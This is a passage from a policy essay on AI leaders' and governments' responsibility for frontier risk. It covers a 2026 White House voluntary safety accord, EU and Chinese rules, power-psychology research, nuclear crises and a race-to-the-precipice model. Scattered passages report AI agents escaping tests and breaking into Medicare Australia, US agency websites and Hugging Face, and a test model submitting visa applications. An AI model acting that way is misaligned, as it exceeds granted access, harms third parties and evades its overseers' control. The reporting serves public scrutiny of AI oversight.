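Leaders have also made restraint more expensive for themselves. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. A company with such commitments needs its revenue to keep growing, and a long pause could ruin it. Amodei had been warning about catastrophe well before Anthropic signed these agreements. A leader who seriously expected to need a long pause would have tried to make sure the company could afford one.

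## What governments have done

Governments have a weaker excuse than companies for doing nothing, because a company that pauses alone may lose ground to its rivals, while a government can make every company in its territory pause at once. The United States is best placed to do this because most frontier AI companies are American. Its main response to the AI incidents of summer 2026 was a one-page set of voluntary commitments.

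### The Washington accord

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House on 29 September 2026. The six were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon came to the meeting but did not sign. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, cites reports that Zuckerberg proposed the accord at a state dinner for Xi Jinping and then drafted it.

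The text is under 400 words long, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). It asks each company to take four steps:

1. Set up "robust internal controls" against dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.
2. Form a team to make sure that its models do not break into other systems.
3. Hire an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work.
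4. Have a committee of its board review the reports from the auditor and from its own staff.

The accord has no penalties, but it says that writing "these steps" into law later "may make sense". The companies that made promises to the White House in 2023 also expected laws to follow. They intended to keep those promises until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force, according to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). Three years later Congress had passed no such law, and Trump accepted another set of promises.

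Public companies have their accounts checked in a similar way, by an outside auditor and a board committee. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a public board to inspect auditors and set their standards, because auditors were paid by the companies they audited. AI auditors have no such board, and the accord does not specify what standard they should apply.

It had no timetable either until 3 December, when the companies and the government agreed on some dates. The companies are to form their teams, hire auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that by 31 January 2027 they must have minimum standards for those controls and "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. A committee could therefore meet before an auditor has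 anything to test. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for completing the audits.

### What "morally binding" could mean

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Any sincere promise is, in that breaking it would be wrong, but vague promises are hard to break. A company that has promised "robust" controls can call almost any controls robust, whereas if it had promised to keep its models off the internet during tests, connecting one would clearly break its word.

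Trump may have meant that the public would shame a company that broke the accord, but people would first have to learn of the breach. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that the auditors' reports go to company directors and not to any public authority. At Meta, the directors owe their seats to Zuckerberg's votes.

Or he may have been hinting at punishment. Görgen reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, spoke of "consequences" for companies that break the agreement but did not say what they would be. The government can punish companies. In June it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives its customers, for example by falsely claiming that an auditor has approved its controls. But companies are more likely to heed a threat if they know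 what would trigger the punishment.

### The case for and against the accord

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety.

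The accord may help most at companies that have done little on safety. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has now promised to have one by the end of the year, and outsiders should be able to learn fairly easily whether it exists. A law would have taken much longer, and legislators might have required the wrong controls, since nobody yet knows which ones work best.

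Critics doubt that the companies gave up much. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" when better models will make hacking incidents more serious. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change to the race itself could reduce the risks.

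Pascal's point about the race is the most damaging, because a company could take all four steps and still train its next model as fast as possible. Amodei signed an accord that does not mention speed, seventeen days after he had called for pacing. He said afterwards that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

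### The promised committee and overseer

At the signing, Trump said he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement. He also suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", but he was only considering this board, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

There is no sign of that board so far. On 4 October Trump instead named four officials to lead what he calls the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The others are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Clayton comes closest to being the promised overseer, because he also helps run a working group on the accord.

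The task force has no budget or statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). It reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that the federal effort the task force coordinates will "ensure that America continues to lead the World". The same officials are therefore supposed to help the industry stay ahead and to oversee it, much as one agency both promoted and regulated BP's drilling before the oil spill.

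The task force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting.

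Michael is building a system for companies to warn the government about break-ins and other incidents. This could be the task force's most useful work, but Ferguson's other job, at the FTC, complicates it. The FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that escaped from tests, so a company that reports an incident candidly may be giving evidence to the person investigating it. Aviation has partly solved this problem. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes their names before the FAA, the aviation regulator, sees the reports.

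### The channel between Washington and Beijing

When Xi visited Washington in the week before the signing, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, China would see an attack from American computers and might mistake it for an act of war. The American government could use the channel to explain what had happened and help stop the agents.

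Görgen recounts how an OpenAI agent got into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health scheme, in June. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox. If the American government learned of an incident affecting China after a similar delay, China might retaliate before the American government could tell it what had happened.

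A communication channel between governments works only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from the American defence secretary.

Trump has objected to further cooperation on the grounds that the United States is ahead. That is a reason to refuse a limit on the speed of development, which would hold back the leading country more, but not to refuse cooperation on accidents, which slows nobody down. American presidents have also accepted limits while ahead. The United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union in 1963, when Kennedy agreed to a direct line to Moscow and then to a treaty banning most nuclear tests.

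### Europe, China and the UN

Governments elsewhere have said more than Trump about the dangers, and some have also passed laws:

| | What leaders said | What they enacted or funded |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The companies understand that they "have to self-police" | A voluntary accord and a task force with no budget |
| European Union | Europe needs safe AI and more of its own | A binding AI law, and support for large computing centres |
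| China | The world needs a new organisation to govern AI | Compulsory checks on many public AI services, and a 60 billion yuan investment fund |
| United Nations | AI needs "responsible pacing" | A scientific panel with no power over companies |

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed binding rules on frontier models. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce any risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine these developers up to three per cent of their worldwide revenue. The EU also ratified a Council of Europe treaty on AI in May 2026.

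But the Act generally does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during such a test, so the Act would largely not have applied to the attack.

The EU has also wavered. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, by up to sixteen months. It had some excuse, because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. The proposal did not cover the duties on frontier models, but it showed how worried Europe was about falling behind. A year later, EU leaders held an informal summit on AI in Dublin, according to the French president's agenda, which appears alongside Élysée's *Declaration on key principles of European security* (2026). Leaders can set priorities at such summits but cannot pass laws there.

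China regulates public AI services more tightly than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register any service that could influence public opinion. The government's main concern is political, and the rules require AI systems to uphold "core socialist values". Like the European law, the rules exempt research on systems that a company has not offered to the public. A nonbinding framework that Chinese officials published in September 2025 also discusses the danger of losing control of AI.

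In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, which China would like to host in Shanghai. This could be a sincere offer, an attempt to gain influence while the United States stays away, or both. China could show it is sincere by letting foreign experts test its companies' strongest unreleased models.

The most forceful week at the UN came in September 2026, shortly before the White House signing. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that safeguards were "unravelling". On the same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. In his farewell address, Secretary-General António Guterres called for pacing AI development. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

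The panel can advise governments, but the General Assembly gave it no power to inspect companies. The Security Council could impose binding rules, but the United States and China can each veto them, so Trump's refusal alone is enough to block them.

Finland and Norway spoke most strongly, but they also have the least to lose, since neither has a frontier company. They could still bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets, as Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to do. A ban would be better evidence of conviction than a speech because it would deprive a country's own people of useful products. Italy did something similar in 2023, when its privacy regulator stopped ChatGPT from operating there. OpenAI made changes and restored the service within about a month.

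In November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Britain, France, Canada and Japan signed, but the United States and China did not. The declaration is more demanding than the Washington accord. Developers promise to be able to shut models down, even during training and internal use, and the signatories accept safety standards overseen by national authorities. But the declaration also has more loopholes. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and governments will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents.

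OpenAI and Anthropic signed both documents, while Google, Meta and SpaceX signed only the one in Washington. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that some of the companies also agreed in December to ten principles that followed a meeting with King Charles in Scotland. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore signed three sets of promises in about ten weeks, and no government can fine either company for breaking those promises.

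### What officials know about the technology

The first part of the test is whether a leader tries to find out about the danger. There is little direct evidence of what legislators know about frontier AI. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) emailed thousands of American state legislators about AI policy and recorded whether they followed up. Stories about AI attracted about as much interest as expert information. The experiment measured attention rather than knowledge, but it gives little reason to think legislators will hear about a danger first from the people who understand it best.

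Congress lost a source of technical advice independent of lobbyists when it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The four leaders of Trump's task force all have law degrees, and none has worked as an AI researcher. Kupor used to be a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that helped fund Leading the Future, the group that discourages politicians from regulating AI.

The task force did at least ask the president's council of science advisers for a report on the risks, covering cybersecurity, biology and the control of AI models. But the members Trump appointed to the council in March 2026 included Zuckerberg, Huang and Sergey Brin of Google. They know AI well and stand to lose a great deal if the report finds that their companies should slow down.

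Government testing institutes are a better source of independent knowledge. Britain gave its AI taskforce an initial £100 million in 2023 and later made it a permanent institute. It has hired researchers from leading AI companies. Congress gave the American equivalent up to $10 million in 2024, less than a tenth as much. Both institutes have tested frontier models before release, but only because the companies agreed. The EU planned about 140 posts for its AI Office, and some of the office's staff promote AI instead of checking it.

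Even well-staffed institutes will miss what companies do not tell them. Görgen reports that OpenAI's agents accessed the websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission in mid-2026. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found the intrusions, which OpenAI had not noticed. OpenAI confirmed them three days before Trump launched a government chatbot and said, without giving evidence, that it could not "in theory, be hacked into".

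By this standard, Britain has made a serious effort to learn about the danger. The American government has made a much smaller effort, although it could do more about the danger than any other government.

### Why governments do less than their leaders' fears suggest

Governments depend on the companies for knowledge. Officials who do not understand a technology tend to let its makers suggest the rules, and Zuckerberg reportedly suggested some. Görgen says that since July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been planning their own standards body, which would define how companies should report incidents. Regulators in other industries rely on companies too, as the FAA relied on Boeing. But the FAA could ground the 737 MAX without Boeing's consent, and did so after the second crash.

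Rivalry makes this worse. Trump worries about China, and European leaders worry about both China and the United States. A government that slows its own companies may give up an advantage without making the world safer, and company heads make the same argument about their rivals. Rivalry is a reason not to order a long pause, but it explains less than leaders suggest, because auditors and compulsory incident reports would barely slow an American company.

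Investment is a more immediate pressure. Rugaber and colleagues note that spending on data centres has boosted American growth and share prices. If a president slowed AI down, investors might lose money within days. He would probably get little credit for preventing a disaster, since nobody would have seen it and it might never have happened anyway.

Elections may do little to push governments the other way, because many people who worry about AI will vote on prices or immigration instead. The Straits Times reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026 in which 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought it would be good to slow AI down. The companies' leaders, by contrast, care about AI policy all year and can pay to influence it. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a campaign group aligned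 with Trump.

That donation does not explain Trump's position, because he revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, before the Brockmans gave the money. He may believe, as others do, that it would be more wrong to delay.

These pressures can explain why a frightened government would hesitate to order a pause, but not why the United States has no federal law requiring companies to report escaped AI agents. California has required large developers to report the most serious safety incidents since January 2026. A similar federal law would hardly slow the companies down, and the government will need those reports to tell China anything useful through the new channel.

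## Whether holding power weakens a sense of responsibility

Rivalry and investors' money put pressure on all leaders, whatever their character. Power may also change their character. "Power tends to corrupt," the historian Lord Acton wrote in 1887. If he was right, founders and presidents could lose the sense of duty they began with. Psychologists have looked for this change in experiments, but mostly on students who held very little power. The records of nuclear crises cover people who held a great deal of power, but there have been few such people and crises.

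### Power and other people's point of view

The best-known experiments appear in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), by the psychologist Adam Galinsky and three colleagues. In one, the researchers had 57 students write about either a time when they had power over someone or a time when someone had power over them. Each student then drew a capital E on their own forehead. A third of those who wrote about having power drew it so that it looked backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12 per cent of the others.

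Another of their experiments gave 42 students a similar writing task. The students then read about a colleague who had a bad meal at a restaurant a friend had recommended and emailed the friend that it was "marvelous, just marvelous". The friend had no way of knowing that this was sarcasm, but students who had written about having power were more likely to assume the friend would notice it. They rated how sincere the email would seem to the friend at 3.74 on average, compared with 4.84 in the low-power group, a difference of 0.77 standard deviations. With so few students, the true difference could have been anywhere from 0.12 to 1.41.

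Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated the restaurant experiment with 2,969 people, most of them students at 20 North American institutions. Galinsky advised on the design. This time the averages were 3.75 and 3.80, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. The top of the plausible range was 0.10, about an eighth of the original result. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the letter E test. Their results were mixed and do not rule out a modest effect in either direction.

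Lammers, Dubois, Galinsky and colleagues (2017) suggest a reason for such failures in *Ease of retrieval moderates the effects of power*. They argue that the writing task's effect depends on how easily people remember an example, because someone who struggles to think of a time when they had power may end up feeling weak. That could be true, but it also shows how little the task resembles holding real power, since a president doesn't need to remember an example to know he has power.

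The restaurant experiment also had no neutral group, so even if the original result had held up, it could have meant that powerless people pay more attention to others rather than that powerful people pay less. *Low power individuals in social power research*, by Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, reviews how researchers in this field have treated the powerless and used control groups.

Other evidence also supports the pessimistic view. *On power and its corrupting effects* (2023), a review of research on power, cites studies in which powerful people felt less compassion and were worse at reading facial expressions. Some of the evidence concerns wealth or social class rather than power over other people. After what happened to the restaurant experiment, it would be wise to repeat the other studies on a large scale before applying their findings to anyone in office.

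### Power and risk

*Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking* (Anderson and Galinsky, 2006) reported five studies of whether power makes people take more risks. Participants who felt powerful gave lower estimates of dangers such as floods and heart disease. When choosing a plan for a car manufacturer that was closing plants, participants whom the researchers had subtly led to think about power preferred a riskier one. Others said they would be more willing to have sex without a condom. In a practice job negotiation, those who felt more powerful revealed more information.

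The participants seem to have taken these risks because they thought the dangers were smaller, not because they had more faith in their own abilities. If company heads are prone to the same optimism, even an honest one may underestimate the odds of disaster. The heads of AI companies don't fit this pattern neatly, though, because several of them rate the danger far higher than most sceptics do.

According to a university press release carried by Newswise, the findings apply to heads of state and chief executives. The experiments, whose participants were students, give little support for that claim. The claim should also have been more cautious because one result was that power had less effect on risk-taking when the powerful person felt responsible.

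### When power makes people feel responsible

A manager's power differs from a student's memory of power because other people depend on the manager. Tost and Johnson (2019), in *The prosocial side of power*, tested the effect of this dependence in three preregistered experiments and a survey of people at work. They found that power over subordinates made people feel more responsible for them, identify with them, and sometimes put their interests first. Their explanation is that people in organisations expect bosses to be considerate, and that bosses can see that others depend on them.

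*When the boss steps up*, which reports two field studies and two experiments, also links power to a stronger sense of responsibility. In the experiments, people assigned to lead a team felt more responsible for an unpleasant task and put more effort into it. The field studies are weaker evidence because employers may promote people who already take responsibility.

This is encouraging, but these researchers mostly measured how responsible leaders felt toward their own teams. An AI company head who feels obliged to protect employees' jobs and shares might find it harder to stop a training run that endangers the public.

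Kai Sassenberg and Annika Scholl, two social psychologists in Germany, have studied how people think about their own power. A new head of department might see the post as an opportunity to carry out a favourite plan, or as a responsibility for the people in the department. With colleagues, they ran experiments in which people with power felt more responsible after thinking about someone else than after thinking about themselves. They also found that leaders who saw power as a responsibility were more willing to take advice. However, people who saw power this way also showed more signs of feeling threatened when the researchers measured the responses of their hearts and blood vessels.

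Sassenberg and two other colleagues had found earlier that people are more attracted to power when they see it as an opportunity. If so, the people who compete hardest for high office may be the least inclined to see it as a burden, even if holding office doesn't change them. The 2024 study *Power shapes power construal* suggests that holding power also changes what people think it is for, partly by making them feel entitled. *Redefining power in social psychology*, a 2025 overview, proposes reminding people in power of their obligations, which may help.

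In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues created a more realistic temptation by letting leaders gain money at their followers' expense. They varied the number of followers and how freely leaders could divide the money. Leaders with more followers reasoned about moral questions in a less principled way, and leaders with more freedom took more for themselves. The second result suggests that limiting what leaders can do may reduce selfish behavior even if their characters can't be improved.

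### From students to heads of state

These experiments can't measure how much holding power changes a president. They last minutes or hours, while Putin has dominated Russia for more than a quarter of a century. Unlike a student who misjudges a restaurant email, a head of government also has advisers to correct mistakes and reason to be careful, though the advisers may be afraid to speak.

Presidents also differ from students before they take office. Years of competition have selected them for confidence, stamina and perhaps ruthlessness. Experimenters can separate the effects of power from those of personality by assigning power at random, which is impossible with a presidency. The experiments are therefore most useful for showing what might matter, such as whether a leader feels answerable to the people at risk, but other kinds of evidence are needed to judge how much it matters in the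 Kremlin or at OpenAI.

### The hubris syndrome

In 2009, David Owen, a neurologist who became Britain's foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed that holding great power, or holding power for a long time, can cause an acquired personality disorder, which they called hubris syndrome. They based the proposal on the lives of American presidents and British prime ministers over the previous century. In *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen*, Owen (2010) acknowledged that he was defining a new syndrome forty years after giving up clinical medicine.

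Owen and Davidson listed 14 features of hubris syndrome. Nine overlap with recognised personality disorders, especially the narcissistic kind. They considered the other five unique to the syndrome, including restlessness and recklessness, identifying completely with one's country or organisation, and disregarding the cost of a course of action because one is sure it is morally right. A leader has the syndrome if they show at least three of the 14 features, including at least one of the five, and developed them after gaining power.

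Selten (2023), in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, wants psychiatrists to take the idea further, but concedes that no official classification includes the syndrome and that few in his profession have discussed it. Leaders with the syndrome would be very unlikely to let anyone examine them. Since 1973 the American Psychiatric Association has also forbidden its members to diagnose public figures they have not examined. Without examinations, it is hard to find out whether two experts would agree on whether the same leader has it.

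It is also unclear whether power causes the condition or merely reveals it. Selten thinks most sufferers functioned well before they gained power, since arrogant people find it hard to win elections. But a careful politician might hide contempt for others until it was safe to show it. Owen says the syndrome tends to fade as people lose power, which would be good evidence that power causes it. Selten, however, cites anecdotal evidence that the lack of self-criticism often persists.

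Without examinations of leaders to rely on, researchers have analysed their speech instead. Selten reports that supposedly hubristic leaders said "we" more often relative to "I". But the researchers had first decided which leaders were hubristic, so this pattern cannot show that the diagnosis is right. A chief executive may also say "we" because he is speaking for a company.

In *Mental states and political decisions*, the war historian Freedman (2011) objects that several of the symptoms are matters of opinion, and asks how anyone can tell when self-confidence becomes "excessive". Margaret Thatcher took an enormous gamble when she sent a fleet to the Falkland Islands in 1982, and people would remember it as reckless if it had failed. This is a serious problem for the diagnosis, but less so for the charge against AI leaders, because we can judge a risk by what someone knew when taking it.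 Anyone who has worked for a powerful person may recognise the behaviour Owen described, and it endangers people whether or not it is an illness.

### Truman in August 1945

Under the order of 25 July 1945 that governed the atomic bombing of Japan, the air force was to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. The president did not have to approve each one, and he gave no separate order for Nagasaki. On 10 August, the day after that attack, General Leslie Groves reported that another bomb would be ready to drop in about a week. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, wrote on the report that nobody was to use the bomb without the president's express authority.

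Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, wrote in his diary that day that Truman had told the cabinet he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was "too horrible". Truman disliked killing "all those kids". He had seen photographs of the destruction at Hiroshima two days earlier.

This is unusually good evidence of awareness, because Marshall's note confirms that Truman's horror changed what the army was allowed to do with the bomb. But Japan had offered to surrender that morning, so Truman also had a diplomatic reason to wait. Ordinary bombing went on, and Truman had not ruled out using the atomic bomb again. On 14 August, before the final surrender arrived, a British diplomat reported him as saying sadly that he might have no choice but to drop one on Tokyo.

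### Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy secretly recorded many of his meetings during the crisis, so historians can hear him weigh the danger. He favoured an air strike at first but chose a naval blockade, even though his generals pressed him to attack. On 27 October a Soviet missile shot down an American aircraft over Cuba and killed its pilot, but Kennedy put off retaliating. Most of his advisers opposed a Soviet offer to trade the missiles in Cuba for American ones in Turkey. Kennedy kept arguing that the offer would seem reasonable to most people, and he secretly accepted it.

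Freedman points out that Kennedy had done much worse in April 1961, when he let the CIA go ahead with an invasion of Cuba without properly questioning its advice. Freedman thinks Kennedy did better the next year because he had learned from this mistake. The case counts against a simple version of Acton's rule, since eighteen months of enormous power had made Kennedy more careful.

Khrushchev's letters also show that he was aware of the danger. On 26 October he warned Kennedy that if they both kept pulling on the rope, they would tighten "the knot of war" until neither could untie it. When Fidel Castro urged him to use nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded, he refused. Moscow also ordered its commander in Cuba not to use the short-range nuclear weapons there without permission. Kennedy did not know that these weapons were on the island, and Soviet forces might have used them against an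 invasion.

Kennedy and Khrushchev both acted much more responsibly in ending the Cuban missile crisis than in bringing it about. Fear of nuclear war plainly changed both men's decisions, but Khrushchev had sent the missiles in secret, and Kennedy had spent months trying to bring down Castro's government. Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen later wrote that the president put the odds of war at "between one out of three and even". By that estimate, Kennedy took an extraordinary risk when he imposed a blockade.

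### Reagan in 1983

Bertrand Russell and Günther Anders thought people could know the facts about nuclear war without being able to imagine one. Reagan's diary suggests that seeing pictures helped him imagine one. In October 1983 he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote that it left him "greatly depressed". He also described a briefing on America's nuclear war plans as "a most sobering experience".

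That November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Some Soviet forces went on alert, perhaps because their commanders feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack. Historians still disagree about how frightened they were. On 18 November, a week after the exercise ended, Reagan wrote that the Soviet leaders were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States should tell them nobody intended to attack them. In January he gave a much more conciliatory speech.

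Reagan's awareness had no effect on the exercise, because he did not yet know about the Soviet alert. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence officer in Germany, noticed the unusual Soviet activity and advised against raising the American alert in response. Reagan also put new missiles in Europe that month, as NATO had planned. The diary is better evidence for a change in his long-term policy, which led to a treaty in 1987 that abolished a whole class of missiles. But his advisers had begun working on better relations with the Soviet Union before he saw the film.

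### Nixon in 1974

In the last weeks before Nixon resigned in August 1974, some officials worried that he was drinking heavily and might do something rash. James Schlesinger, his secretary of defence, later said that he had told military commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from the White House. Nixon had the sole authority to order a nuclear strike, so Schlesinger probably had no right to do this.

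No written instruction has come to light, and the story rests largely on what Schlesinger said afterwards. There is no good evidence that Nixon considered using nuclear weapons that summer, and he had renounced biological weapons five years earlier. The episode is weak evidence about Nixon's own sense of responsibility, but it does show that Schlesinger, who worked closely with him, was not willing to rely on it.

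### Arkhipov and Petrov

On 27 October 1962, while Kennedy and Khrushchev were trying to end the missile crisis, American navy crews were dropping small warning charges around a Soviet submarine near Cuba, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, the exhausted captain thought that war might have begun and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped calm him, and the submarine surfaced. Other Soviet submariners have disputed parts of this account, including how close the captain came to firing.

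Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983 when a satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. He thought a real attack would involve many more, and he did not trust the new system, so he reported a false alarm although he was not sure. Sunlight on clouds had probably triggered the warning. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for radar to confirm the attack, so it is an exaggeration to say that he alone saved the world.

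Both men had much less power than the leaders above them, but they had information that the leaders lacked. Petrov knew how unreliable the satellites were, whereas the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, would have had only a warning and a few minutes to respond. A leader's sense of responsibility helps little in such a situation unless it has already influenced the equipment, the training and the time allowed for questioning a warning.

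### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 9 August 1945. It is tempting to infer that leaders can handle destructive power responsibly. The first difficulty is that 81 years is not very long. If the chance of nuclear war were the same each year, and each year were independent of the others, the odds of getting this far would be:

| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of 81 years without one |
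|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 92 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 44 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 19 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 2 per cent |

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 makes a yearly risk of 5 per cent hard to believe, but it barely helps to distinguish a risk of 0.1 per cent from one of 1 per cent. Someone who thought those two equally likely in 1945 should now favour the lower one by only about two to one. Over a century, however, a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent gives about a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war, while 1 per cent gives a 63 per cent chance.

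Even if the risk has been low, the cause could be deterrence, since a leader who cares only about staying alive and in power will avoid a war that would end both. To see whether responsibility also plays a part, we need cases where nobody could easily have struck back. Truman did not use atomic bombs in Korea, although China had none and the Soviet Union had few. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, nor did Britain use them against Argentina. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that leaders held back partly because they had come to see such weapons as abhorrent. They also had practical reasons, such as a shortage of suitable targets and the anger of allies. But Tannenwald's evidence includes what officials said to one another in private, and some of them plainly had moral objections to using the weapons.

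Dean Acheson, who had advised Kennedy to bomb the Cuban missile sites, later attributed the peaceful outcome to "plain dumb luck". Luck must have played some part, because Kennedy could not have restrained a submarine captain he did not know was armed with a nuclear torpedo. If there have been ten incidents as dangerous as that one, each with a one in twenty chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of surviving all ten would be about 60 per cent. We could therefore easily have avoided war even in a very dangerous world. Believers in deterrence can reply that one in twenty is too high, since several more people would have had to make mistakes before a war began. Counting near misses can't settle this, because we don't know how each would have continued.

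A sense of responsibility therefore deserves some of the credit, most clearly for Truman's order and the end of the Cuban crisis. This conclusion is harder to apply to AI. A president who is horrified by nuclear war can usually prevent one by not using the weapons, and can see from photographs of Hiroshima what using them would do. The head of an AI company has no photographs of a comparable AI disaster, and to prevent one would have to interrupt work that hundreds of people are doing every day.

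## Whether one leader can hold back alone

When Truman stopped the atomic bombing of Japan, no other country had a bomb. The heads of AI companies say they are less free to hold back, because a less careful rival will overtake any company that slows down alone. If they are right, we can hardly blame them for not slowing down. But they are making two claims, that holding back alone would ruin the company and that it would not make anyone safer, and either could be false.

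### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned this worry into a mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, the result is a disaster for everyone.

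A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two companies, µ and *e* are both 1, and neither company knows how able it is. If both take every precaution, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning and there is no risk of disaster. If one company then lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 per cent. Its chance of winning without a disaster is 0.595 × 0.9, or 53.6 per cent, which is more than the 50 per cent it had before. The other company has the same reason to lower its safety, and once both are at 0.9, each would gain by going lower.

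The two companies stop at 0.5, where each has a 25 per cent chance of success. If one company went down to 0.4, its chance would fall to 23.8 per cent, and if it went back up to 0.6, its chance would fall to 24.3 per cent. Neither can do better by moving alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is now 50 per cent, and each company is half as likely to succeed as when both were careful.

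When no team knows anyone's ability, each chooses a safety level of µ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, or 1 if that figure is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own ability or everyone's. With µ still at 1, the chance of disaster is:

| Companies | Enmity | Nobody knows any company's ability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
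| 2 | 1 | 50 per cent | 67 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 56 per cent | 42 per cent |
| 5 | 1 | 80 per cent | 83 per cent | 83 per cent |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60 per cent | 72 per cent | 67 per cent |

More rivals make the race more dangerous because each company is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by taking risks that would make its own victory unsafe. More information also makes the race more dangerous, because a company that knows it is weak will gamble, and a leading company that sees a rival close behind will drop precautions to stay ahead.

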